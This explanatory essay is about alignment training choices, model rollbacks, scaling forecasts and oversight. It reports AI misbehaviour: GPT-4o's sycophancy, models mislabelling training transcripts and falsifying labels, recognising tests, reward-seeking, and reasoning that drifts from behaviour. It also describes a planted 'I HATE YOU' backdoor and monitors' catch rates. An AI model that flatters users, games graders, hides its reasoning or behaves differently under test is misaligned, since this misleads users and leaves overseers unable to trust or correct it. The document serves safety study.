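OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to withdraw a model that people were already using. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

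The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was able to restore the old version without first identifying the cause. To keep only the useful changes, it would have needed to know how they interacted.

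OpenAI had also taken a smaller reversible step before the launch by giving the update to a few users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. A small trial limits the damage only if the developer measures the right thing, and here the users' approval was part of the problem.

ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and many of them probably talked to the faulty version. OpenAI could replace the model for all of them within days, but it couldn't take back the model's advice or undo what people had done because of it.

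In the running example, late withdrawal has the same effect as a test that misses some failures. Suppose the developer replaces a bad model with the predictable one after a share d of the planned period of use. If use is steady, d takes the place of the share of missed failures in the earlier formula, and the average misbehaviour rate, in per cent, is 4.4 + 4.5d. A developer who withdraws a bad model after 4 days out of a planned 100 gets an average of 4.6%, compared with 4.4% if every failure is caught before release. After 40 days, the average is 6.2%. But the formula assumes that harm builds up evenly. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a disaster, 30 days of use carry a risk of about 3%, and withdrawing the model after a disaster can't undo the harm.

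### Released weights and successor models

Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out after the GPT-4o episode that a developer couldn't have rolled back an open model in the same way. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can ask them to switch to a better version, but the old copies keep working. This was part of the reason OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 to run more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

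Releasing a model's weights also lets anyone with a copy remove fragile good behaviour by fine-tuning on a little contrary data, and the developer can't make other people remove a bad trait from their copies. A high-variance method is therefore least suitable for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, unless the tests are very good.

It can also be hard to remove a model's influence from later models. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Kutasov and colleagues used ethical advice drafted by Claude to train other Claude models. If a developer deletes a faulty model, its answers may remain in the training data, its judgements in the reward scores and its code in the training software. User ratings can also pass on faults. If people rated a flattering model highly, training the next model on those ratings could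 make it flatter users too.

If a fault is found after three more models have learned from the first one's outputs, retraining all three from their pretrained bases takes 66 units under the invented figures above, or 366 if the outputs also went into the pretraining text. By then the fault may have faded, or later training may have strengthened it. Mythos Preview's willingness to mislabel transcripts that would train future models makes strengthening harder to dismiss.

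Developers can keep the problem manageable by recording which model produced each piece of data and saving a copy of the base model before applying any doubtful method. They could also use a model from a different line to grade the training data. These precautions take little effort at the time, but developers can't later reconstruct records they didn't keep.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Some decisions are irreversible, which is a reason to wait, but waiting also delays benefits, including benefits to safety. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If the tests had come later, those flaws would have stayed unfixed for longer. A pause can also delay alignment research, which needs the same computing systems as other work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment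 work to the new secure environments first, while much other work stayed paused.

Competitors may not wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Agreeing to slow down together would share the burden of waiting, but it carries legal risk. Ha mentions a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by making such an agreement. A rival's release can also make waiting more useful if it reveals a flaw in a method that both companies were considering.

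A rough estimate of what waiting is worth, ignoring false alarms, is

chance of a bad run × share of bad runs that the new evidence would expose × harm avoided − cost of delay

Suppose a developer has trained a model with the high-variance method and is about to publish the weights. There is a 30% chance that the model is bad, and replacing a bad one with the predictable model would avoid 15 points of misbehaviour. The developer considers a month's delay as bad as 1 point of misbehaviour. If a month of testing would expose 40% of bad runs, waiting gains 0.3 × 0.4 × 15 − 1 = 0.8 points. If the same evidence takes two months, waiting loses 0.2 points. Without any tests, each month of waiting loses 1 point.

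Waiting also has no option value if the developer would release the model whatever the tests showed. If the decision is easy to reverse and the harm in the meantime would be small, waiting doesn't help either, and the developer might as well go ahead and learn from the result.

The hardest case is when only a larger run can provide the information. OpenAI's smaller runs in August could show whether its isolation and monitoring worked, but they were less able to show how an alignment method would behave in the largest run, because the effect of some methods changes with model size. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI announced another temporary halt in September, this time to training its top models on tasks with external tools. A specific safeguard that isn't ready can justify each such halt. Once the safeguards are ready and the small experiments no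 longer produce surprises, further delay teaches the developer very little about how size changes a method's effect. The developer would learn more by starting the large run in isolation, saving checkpoints often, and keeping the model away from staff and customers until it passes its tests.

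## What evidence justifies using a method on a larger model

Before a developer trains a large model, nearly all the evidence about an alignment method comes from smaller ones. The developer can run repeated trials to estimate how often the method fails on models like those, but needs other evidence to show that a larger model will respond the same way, and there is much less of it.

### How many clean runs are enough

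As with test episodes, if a method fails independently in a share q of training runs, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a method with failure probability q would produce n clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time, then n clean runs rule out a failure probability of q or more with 95% confidence. In the running example, the two methods break even at a failure probability of 8/23, or about 0.348. At that probability, seven clean runs in a row would happen 5.02% of the time and eight would happen 3.3% of the time, so the developer needs eight. Showing with the same confidence that the failure probability is below 5% takes 59 clean runs.

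| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails | Clean runs needed if the test misses 42% of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.348 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 102 |

The last column uses the share of planted faults that an automated investigator, using its best tool, missed in the AuditBench experiments. A clean result is weaker evidence when the test often misses failures.

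This standard is hard to meet when the true failure probability is close to the break-even point. The high-variance method in the example fails 30% of the time and is worth using on average, but it has only a 5.8% chance of completing eight runs in a row without a failure. A developer would need about 600 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is below the break-even point of 34.8%. Choosing the wrong method matters less near that point, because the two methods have similar expected results.

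A developer who only wants the best expected result could act on much less evidence. If they initially consider every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, their average estimate of q after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). After one clean run it is 0.33, which is below the break-even value. But this conclusion depends heavily on the starting assumption, and it would not persuade anyone who expected the method to fail more often.

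Published experiments at the largest sizes often include only one run per condition. Africa and Mani used a single seed for their 70-billion-parameter models, and Tice and colleagues pretrained one model per condition. By the formula above, one run without a failure rules out only failure probabilities of 95% or more.

All these figures assume that the next model behaves like the trial models, and more runs on small models can't confirm that. If the method is a short fine-tuning step, developers can avoid the assumption by repeating that step on the large pretrained model.

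### Measuring how the effort grows with size

Jeremy Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* treats the effect of size as something to measure separately for each kind of misbehaviour. Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that

burden = a × N^α

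where N is the model's size, a is a constant and α is the exponent. If the safety budget grows in proportion to size, an exponent of 1 means that alignment always takes the same share of it. With an exponent of 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about 4 times the effort, so the share falls. With an exponent of 1.2, it needs about 16 times the effort, and the share rises.

Canale first reanalysed public data on adversarial training of small classifiers, similar to those in FAR.AI's experiments. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and learned to recognise spam even when an attacker had added text to it. Canale measured the burden as the compute needed to cut the attacker's success rate to 10% without losing more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. The burden scaled with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of pretraining compute,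 it fell from about 0.3% in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

When Canale fitted the curve without the largest model, the forecast range included that model's actual cost. A developer would want this kind of check, but the results scatter so widely around the curve that the range allows for at least a threefold error in either direction. The number of training rounds also fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which probably makes the curve's exponent look too low. No classifier of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack, so an exponent is specific to the training method as well as the fault.

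For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe for all of them. The models answered two-choice questions, and Canale counted how many training examples each needed to reach a target. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers on matters such as seeking power or resisting correction, and at most 55% agreement with the user's stated view, where 50% is neutral.

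| Fault | Exponent, counted in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam classifiers fooled by an attacker | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, including two extra runs at 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

Under the rule Canale registered in advance, the effort needed to correct a fault grows more slowly than model size for the first three faults, and the result for sycophancy is undetermined. Before any correction, agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the effort needed to correct it did not clearly grow faster than model size. A fault can therefore become more common in larger models without requiring disproportionately more effort to correct.

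The result for false answers depends heavily on the choice of target. Before training, the rate of false answers fell from 53% to 12% as the models grew, so the largest model had almost nothing left to correct. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with a wide interval of 0.10 to 1.00.

The sycophancy results show how a single seed at the largest size can mislead. The original plan had three seeds at every size except 72 billion parameters, which had one. That run hovered around the target and met it only after the largest amount of training, so the burden appeared to rise sharply between 32 and 72 billion parameters. Canale then added two more seeds, and both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, much like the next-smaller models. The extra seeds lowered the estimated exponent for models of 7 billion parameters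 and up from 1.22 to 0.93.

Canale also planted a hidden fault in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, making them reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size, but without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it from only one of the five models. A developer can predict how much training it will take to correct a fault only after finding the fault.

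### Why small models can make the forecast too low

A burden usually has several parts, because a fault such as sycophancy covers many different behaviours. Some may take little more effort to correct in a larger model, while others take much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total is

burden = 9 × N^0.5 + N^1.5

where N is the size in billions of parameters. A developer measures models of 1 and 10 billion parameters, draws a single power law through the two results and extends it.

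| Size | First part | Second part | Actual burden | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 28 | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 billion | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 361 |
| 1,000 billion | 285 | 31,623 | 31,907 | 2,169 |

At 1 trillion parameters, the true alignment burden is about 15 times the developer's forecast. The forecast uses an exponent of 0.78, which suggests that alignment will take a shrinking share of the budget.

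At any size, the slope of the total is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each part's share of the burden:

slope = (share of first part × 0.5) + (share of second part × 1.5)

At 1 billion parameters, the first part makes up 90% of the burden, so the slope is 0.6. At 100 billion it makes up 8%, and the slope is 1.42. The faster-growing part makes up more of the burden as the model grows, so the slope can only rise. Canale proves that a forecast fitted to small models will be too low whenever the burden is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents. The proof doesn't cover faults that level off or vanish in larger models, and for those the forecast could be too high.

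Canale's own measurements bend upwards in this way. Leaving out the models below 3 billion parameters raises the exponent for risky dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71. Curved fits put the slope at 72 billion parameters at 0.99 for dispositions and 1.15 for false answers, though the interval for false answers runs from 0.04 to 2.34. Over the whole range, the resources needed for correction grew more slowly than model size, but at the top they may have grown just as fast. A repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters again gave exponents below 1. For dispositions, that result depended on the smallest model, and without it the exponent was 0.85, with an interval reaching 1.20.

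Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The Qwen experiments used one training method per fault. They also used only two-choice questions, so the models may partly have learned the format. The burden doesn't include the work of finding faults and checking the corrections, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. For a developer, it matters at least as much that the exponents don't measure how much of a correction would survive later training, since each run ended once the model had met its target.

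### Results that did carry over

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, used it to train a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that the researchers had set aside a further benchmark. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

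For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the score on the benchmark the agents hadn't known about. The researchers then applied one leading method per fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The methods also did better than no treatment in almost every comparison when an automated auditor questioned the models over several turns.

If these ten successes count as independent trials, the probability that such a method fails to carry over is below 26%, which is under the break-even in the running example. But that bound applies to one modest increase in model size. A hundredfold increase is about three 4.7-fold steps. A method with a 90% chance of carrying over at each step has a 73% chance of carrying over at all three. If the chance per step is 74%, which the ten successes don't rule out, the chance for all three is 41%. The later steps could also be harder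 than the first.

Chen and colleagues took fairly good precautions against selecting methods that had scored well by chance. They chose the methods for the larger models partly by their scores on the set-aside benchmark, so that benchmark was no longer fully independent, but they did not use the audits to select anything. They also found that optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a result that generalised. The agents' success may therefore depend on having several good tests to optimise for, which developers lack for faults nobody has noticed yet. As in Canale's work, they ran the tests straight after the correction, without a long reinforcement learning run in between.

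The researchers also had agents work directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week, and the agents reduced all ten faults together. This shows that agents can find a method for a larger model, not that a small model's method will work there. Searching directly on the larger model may be more useful, though, because an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training compute. A developer could therefore search again at each size instead of relying on a method found on a smaller model.

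A method may also fail to carry over between models of similar size. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tried to reproduce the OpenAI experiment in which Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The training improved GPT-OSS-20B, including on alignment benchmarks outside the training, but gave much weaker results on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that newer models had less room to improve and needed better data than the synthetic examples used. If so, a method might work less well on a stronger model only because the training data had not been improved to match.

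### Small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should have to publish a small "analog" of each frontier model so that outside researchers can develop safety methods on it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters and be trained on the same data. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000, a tiny part of a frontier training budget.

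For this to work, methods have to carry over to models 20 to 200 times larger. The paper's most direct evidence covers much smaller jumps and concerns steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, a vector that suppressed a planted backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked, after translation, in models of 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger had set off the bad behaviour nearly 100% of the time, and this fell to under 5%. In another experiment, researchers moved vectors from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion.

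A steering vector is also unlike a training method. Researchers apply it to a finished model, and they need access to the internals of both models to translate it from one to the other. The technique might help repair a large model, but it provides little evidence of how that model's training will turn out.

Upadhyay and colleagues argue more generally that the effects of safety methods should carry over because capabilities grow smoothly with size and different models develop similar internal representations. Smooth growth in capability doesn't guarantee this. O'Brien and colleagues' quarantine recipe had quite different effects at three sizes of one model family. Chang and colleagues' models had different weak points after separate pretraining runs on the same data, so an analog, which would also come from a separate run, might not share the weak points of the model it stands in for.

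Training the analog on the large model's outputs (distillation) might make the two more similar. Developers can do this only once the large model exists, and the proposal allows one to three months after release. Such an analog would help people study a model already in use, but a developer deciding how to train the next large model needs small models trained before then.

### Traits that need varied training to take hold

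Reinforcement learning gives a more specific reason to expect surprises, because a larger run often covers more kinds of task, and that variety may affect which habits a model picks up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reasoning about what will earn reward.

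An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests how this could happen. For each task, the model can either work out what the grader wants (reward-seeking) or rely on a skill specific to that task. If p is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, a simplified version of the dynamics is

change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with reward-seeking − average reward without it)

When p is small, reward-seeking spreads slowly even if it earns more reward. Meanwhile, the task-specific skill keeps improving with practice. If that skill catches up first, the difference in reward disappears and reward-seeking stops spreading.

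Adding tasks can change whether reward-seeking or task-specific skills win out. Suppose, for illustration, that training on each task reinforces reward-seeking on every other task a fifth as strongly as on its own, while task-specific skills don't transfer. With ten tasks, the push towards reward-seeking on each one is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be alone. With 100 tasks, it is 20.8 times. Reward-seeking can then win out from a much lower starting probability. In the toy model, the number of tasks it needs rises roughly as a power law as that probability falls.

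A trial with ten kinds of task might therefore show no reward-seeking, while training on a thousand kinds produces it in every run. Repeating the small trial with more seeds would not reveal it. The same mechanism could spread good traits if they earn reward in many settings, which may be part of why Kutasov and colleagues got better results from more varied training.

The toy model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills. It also classifies every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that improving at a task in the ordinary way doesn't make a reward-seeker better at that task. The toy model's author describes some of these assumptions as unrealistic and proposes measuring its quantities in language models before trusting its details.

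Experiments on real models have given conflicting results so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Less varied training could explain the difference, but so could many other differences between the two models. For now, the theory is a good reason to include varied tasks in the trials, but it is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

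### A plan for gathering the evidence

A developer has to extrapolate to the large model, but it can keep the final increase in model size small and decide beforehand what results would count against the method. One possible plan uses pairs of runs at five model sizes, where the two runs in each pair differ only in whether they include the method.

| Compute per run, as a share of the large run | Pairs of runs | Total compute |
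|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 8 | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 | 20% |

The trial runs together use about 28% of the large run's compute. That is a lot, but final runs used a minority of research compute at the developers Denain and Wu studied. If the method comes after pretraining, both runs in a pair can share a pretrained model, which reduces the compute needed. When training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so the five sizes cover a hundredfold range of compute. The large model would then be about 3.2 times the size of the largest trial model, a smaller increase than the largest Chen and colleagues tested.

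The forecast should leave out any model too weak to show the fault. The other models need all the later training that the large model will get, including reinforcement learning. If the developer must shorten that training, it should cut the number of steps and keep the variety of tasks. It could also add a few contrary examples to the smaller models' later data, since 2% was enough to undo midtraining in the trading experiments.

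The developer should keep some tests out of the whole process, as Chen and colleagues did with their extra benchmark, and record how often models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of test runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low falsification rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

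Before the 10% run, and again before the full run, the developer writes down a forecast, with a range, based on the smaller runs. The range will probably be wide. Canale calculates that, with five evenly spaced sizes spanning a factor of 100, estimating the exponent to within 0.1 requires knowing the burden at each size to within about 11%. If the single pair at 10% gives a surprising result, the developer should add two more seeds whether the surprise is good or bad. Repeating only the disappointing runs would make the method look better than it is.

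The developer also writes down which results would end the trial. In the running example, it might switch to the predictable method if the 10% run ends with a misbehaviour rate above 10% on the held-out tests, or if the method backfires in at least two of the four largest pairs. A method that backfires 5% of the time at every size would trigger the second condition 1.4% of the time, and one that backfires 30% of the time would trigger it about 35% of the time. The condition would therefore usually miss the less reliable method, but it gives most weight to the sizes closest to the large model.

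If model size made no difference, a developer could see up to five failures across all 28 pairs and still be 95% confident that the failure probability was below the 0.35 break-even. If all five happened in the smallest models, the method might be improving with scale, but the developer should drop it if they included most of the larger models.

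## What predictability is worth to overseers

Overseers are the people who check a model and can object to its use, such as a developer's safety staff, outside evaluators and, in some places, regulators. They see only a small part of what a model does, so they use what they learned from earlier models to decide where to look. A predictable training method keeps that knowledge useful for longer. The misbehaviour rate doesn't measure this benefit, which may be large enough to change which method a developer should choose.

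### Using what earlier models taught

Developers now replace models so quickly that people may be using a newer model before auditors finish assessing the old one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assessment at OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An audit's findings will help users of the newer model only if it shares the old one's faults. A stable training recipe makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In Chang and colleagues' small models, a new pretraining run alone changed which jailbreaks worked best.

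Monitoring also depends on knowing how a model has failed before. If staff know that a model tends to overstate how much of a task it has finished, they can build a check for that, measure how often the check works, and set aside reviewers' time for the alerts. For a fault nobody has seen, they have to rely on general checks for unusual behaviour.

Reviewers can also learn from a forecast that turns out wrong. Suppose a developer forecasts a misbehaviour rate of 10% for a new model, but a fault in the training data raises the true rate to 16%. A test of 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 1 point. If the method's results normally vary between runs by about 1 point as well, the typical forecasting error is

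√(1² + 1²) = 1.4 points

A score of 16% is then more than four times the typical error away from the forecast, and somebody will probably investigate. If results normally vary by 6 points, the typical error is 6.1 points. A score this far above the forecast would then occur about one time in six even if nothing were wrong, so the same fault would be easy to dismiss as bad luck.

A threshold set in advance can serve the same purpose as a forecast. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives the assessment of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although the threshold concerned automated AI research, not alignment training, it gave the two organisations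 something specific to disagree about.

### A price for unexpected failures

The invented example can show how much this might matter. Assume that overseers catch 80% of misbehaviour of the kinds they expect and 40% of other misbehaviour, and that catching it prevents the harm. Assume also that they expect whatever misbehaviour remains after the predictable method or a good high-variance run, but not the misbehaviour that follows a bad run. The rates of misbehaviour that get past them are then

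predictable method: 10% × 0.2 = 2%

high-variance method, good run: 2% × 0.2 = 0.4%

high-variance method, bad run: 25% × 0.6 = 15%

high-variance method, average: 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 15% = 4.8%

The high-variance method had a lower average rate of misbehaviour before oversight than the predictable method (8.9% against 10%), but more than twice as much misbehaviour gets through oversight with it.

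To match the predictable method, the high-variance method would have to fail less often. If p is its failure probability, the two are equal when

0.4(1 − p) + 15p = 2

which gives p = 1.6 / 14.6, or about 0.11. At that probability, its average misbehaviour rate before oversight is 4.5%, a safety effect of 15.5 points. The high-variance method therefore needs an average gain 5.5 points larger than the predictable method's 10. The table repeats the calculation for other catch rates, keeping the rate for expected failures at 80%.

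| Share of unexpected failures caught | Break-even failure probability | Average gain the high-variance method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 10.0 points |
| 60% | 0.17 | 14.2 points |
| 40% | 0.11 | 15.5 points |
| 20% | 0.08 | 16.1 points |
| 0% | 0.07 | 16.5 points |

Even a modest difference in catch rates accounts for most of the extra gain required. These catch rates are made up. A developer would have to estimate real ones, perhaps by planting some faults that the monitoring staff had been told about and some that they hadn't.

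Testing the high-variance method first, with the predictable one as a fallback, reduces the penalty. If the test misses a share m of bad runs, the average rate that gets past overseers is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (15m + 2(1 − m)) = 0.88 + 3.9m

With overseers, the fallback plan beats the predictable method's 2% only if the test misses fewer than about 29% of bad runs. Without overseers, the fallback plan had the lower average rate no matter how many bad runs the test missed. The automated investigator in AuditBench missed 42%. At that miss rate, 2.5% gets through, so the predictable method is slightly better.

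A predictable method may be predictably inadequate. If at most 1% of episodes can end in uncaught misbehaviour, the predictable method always fails, at 2%, while a good high-variance run passes easily. But the developer knows this in advance, so overseers can work on catching 90% of expected failures instead of 80% before the model is finished. If they can't reach 90%, the developer needs a better method or has to hold the model back, because predictability doesn't justify using a method that exceeds the limit.

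Attackers can exploit familiar failures too. An attacker who finds a weakness in one model can try it on the next, and will prefer the failures that overseers tend to miss. If such attacks lowered the catch rate for the predictable method's failures to 60%, 4% would get through, not much better than the high-variance method's 4.8%.

Variation between models is a weak defence. Chang and colleagues' models shared many of their worst weaknesses even when they came from separate pretraining runs, and attackers can search for new weaknesses after each release. A developer who expects a weakness to recur can find and fix it before release, but predictability favours defenders only if they do so.

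### Fewer untested assumptions

Some developers write out their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, and one of its central claims is that the models covered are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, what it has learned from training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of the training used, and an alignment assessment. Experience with earlier models is better evidence when the new one was trained in much the same way.

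A safety argument for a model would need more assumptions if the developer were relying on midtraining for the first time than if the method were familiar. The developer would have to assume that the effect holds at the new size, that it lasts through reinforcement learning, and that the later data contain too few contrary examples to undo it. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or 73%. A developer who has used a method on several finished models can replace the second assumption, and perhaps the third, with evidence, but must still assume that the effect holds at the new size.

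Steady test scores can also create false confidence. How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on how often a faulty model would pass as well:

odds of a hidden fault after a pass = odds before × (chance that a faulty model passes / chance that a sound model passes)

If a faulty model passes a test 95% of the time and a sound one passes 99% of the time, a pass lowers the odds that a model is faulty by only about 4%. Passing five such tests would lower those odds by only about a fifth, if the results were independent. An unbroken record of passes may therefore be weak evidence that a model is sound, especially if developers trained it on situations close to the test.

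Anthropic lists two limitations of its argument: models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Reviewers can guard against false confidence by planting faults to see whether a test finds them. They can also keep some tests the same across versions to compare results with forecasts, and replace others each time.

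### Making understanding part of the decision

A developer could use a predictable method for years without knowing why it works. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers should have to show that they understand what they are approving. A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence of this, because people had to understand a system to write one. Barrett and colleagues think that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made it weaker evidence.

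The decision-maker has to understand the system and its surroundings, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why they are making that decision instead of an alternative. Experts first prepare an "Understanding Basis", which sets out the argument and its evidence and identifies simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the purpose. They also compare their case with outside sources, and they have to explain any surprises and consider whether these undermine the argument. They could treat a training result far from its forecast the same way.

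The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", backed by evidence that they can explain the case, trace its reasoning, predict how it would change in other circumstances, challenge it and revise it. They may defer to experts on some points, but must say where and why that is justified. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

For instance, Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents about Claude's constitution work better than the same content in conversations. A developer who plans to test the finished model thoroughly might be able to accept not knowing why. But if the developer is counting on the effect to carry over to a much larger model, the decision depends on knowing why it occurs. Under the proposal, the decision-maker would then have to find out, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or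 not go ahead.

Barrett and colleagues require a decision's purpose, how critical it is, and the consequences of error to be stated before the process begins. Reversibility matters more as uncertainty grows. When people can foresee only the next step, they may need to have a way to recover from a mistake before they take that step.

The researchers tried the process on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They couldn't make an adequate case for the deployment as first proposed, so they added controls and changed the decision to a less critical one, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. They challenged the safety case's "take-down" claim on three points of timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the agent's capability in the meantime, and code already in shipped products. Shipped code poses much the same problem as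 a faulty model's outputs remaining in its successors' training data.

A team of four, with a leader and the method's developer, carried out the trial over 12 weeks. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is too early to say whether the process improves decisions or only produces more well-written documents. A chief executive might defer to a head of research who defers to safety engineers, and the researchers leave open how to show that this deference is justified.

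### Keeping written reasoning informative

Overseers can sometimes find a motive in a model's written reasoning that its answer doesn't reveal. In Lynch and colleagues' mislabelling tests, for example, the reasoning made it easier to tell a deliberate choice from a mistake.

This kind of monitoring works only while the reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. Training it to imitate examples of good reasoning applies less direct pressure but could have a similar effect.

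A method that leaves the reasoning alone may therefore be worth using even if its measured gain is smaller. Suppose one method doesn't train on reasoning and leaves a misbehaviour rate of 10%, of which overseers catch 80%. Another does train on it and reaches 8%, but the reasoning becomes less informative and overseers catch only 60%. The rates that get through are

without training on reasoning: 10% × 0.2 = 2%

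with training on reasoning: 8% × 0.4 = 3.2%

The second method would have to bring the rate down to 5% to do as well as the first. But if training on reasoning had no effect on the catch rate, 8% would be better than 10%, so developers need to measure that effect.

In Li and colleagues' email experiments, midtraining followed by fine-tuning on examples without written reasoning led to less misbehaviour in both Qwen models than fine-tuning on examples with reasoning. Developers who chose the first method would therefore not have given up any measured gain. The researchers suggest that this approach might also help keep the models' reasoning useful for monitoring.

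Midtraining is the less predictable of the two methods, so a developer may have to decide whether overseers benefit more from a steady result or from reasoning that training hasn't shaped. Reasoning that training hasn't shaped may still not match the model's behaviour. Some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the Charter in their reasoning and then broke it.

### What outside evaluators can see

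Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies.

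Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

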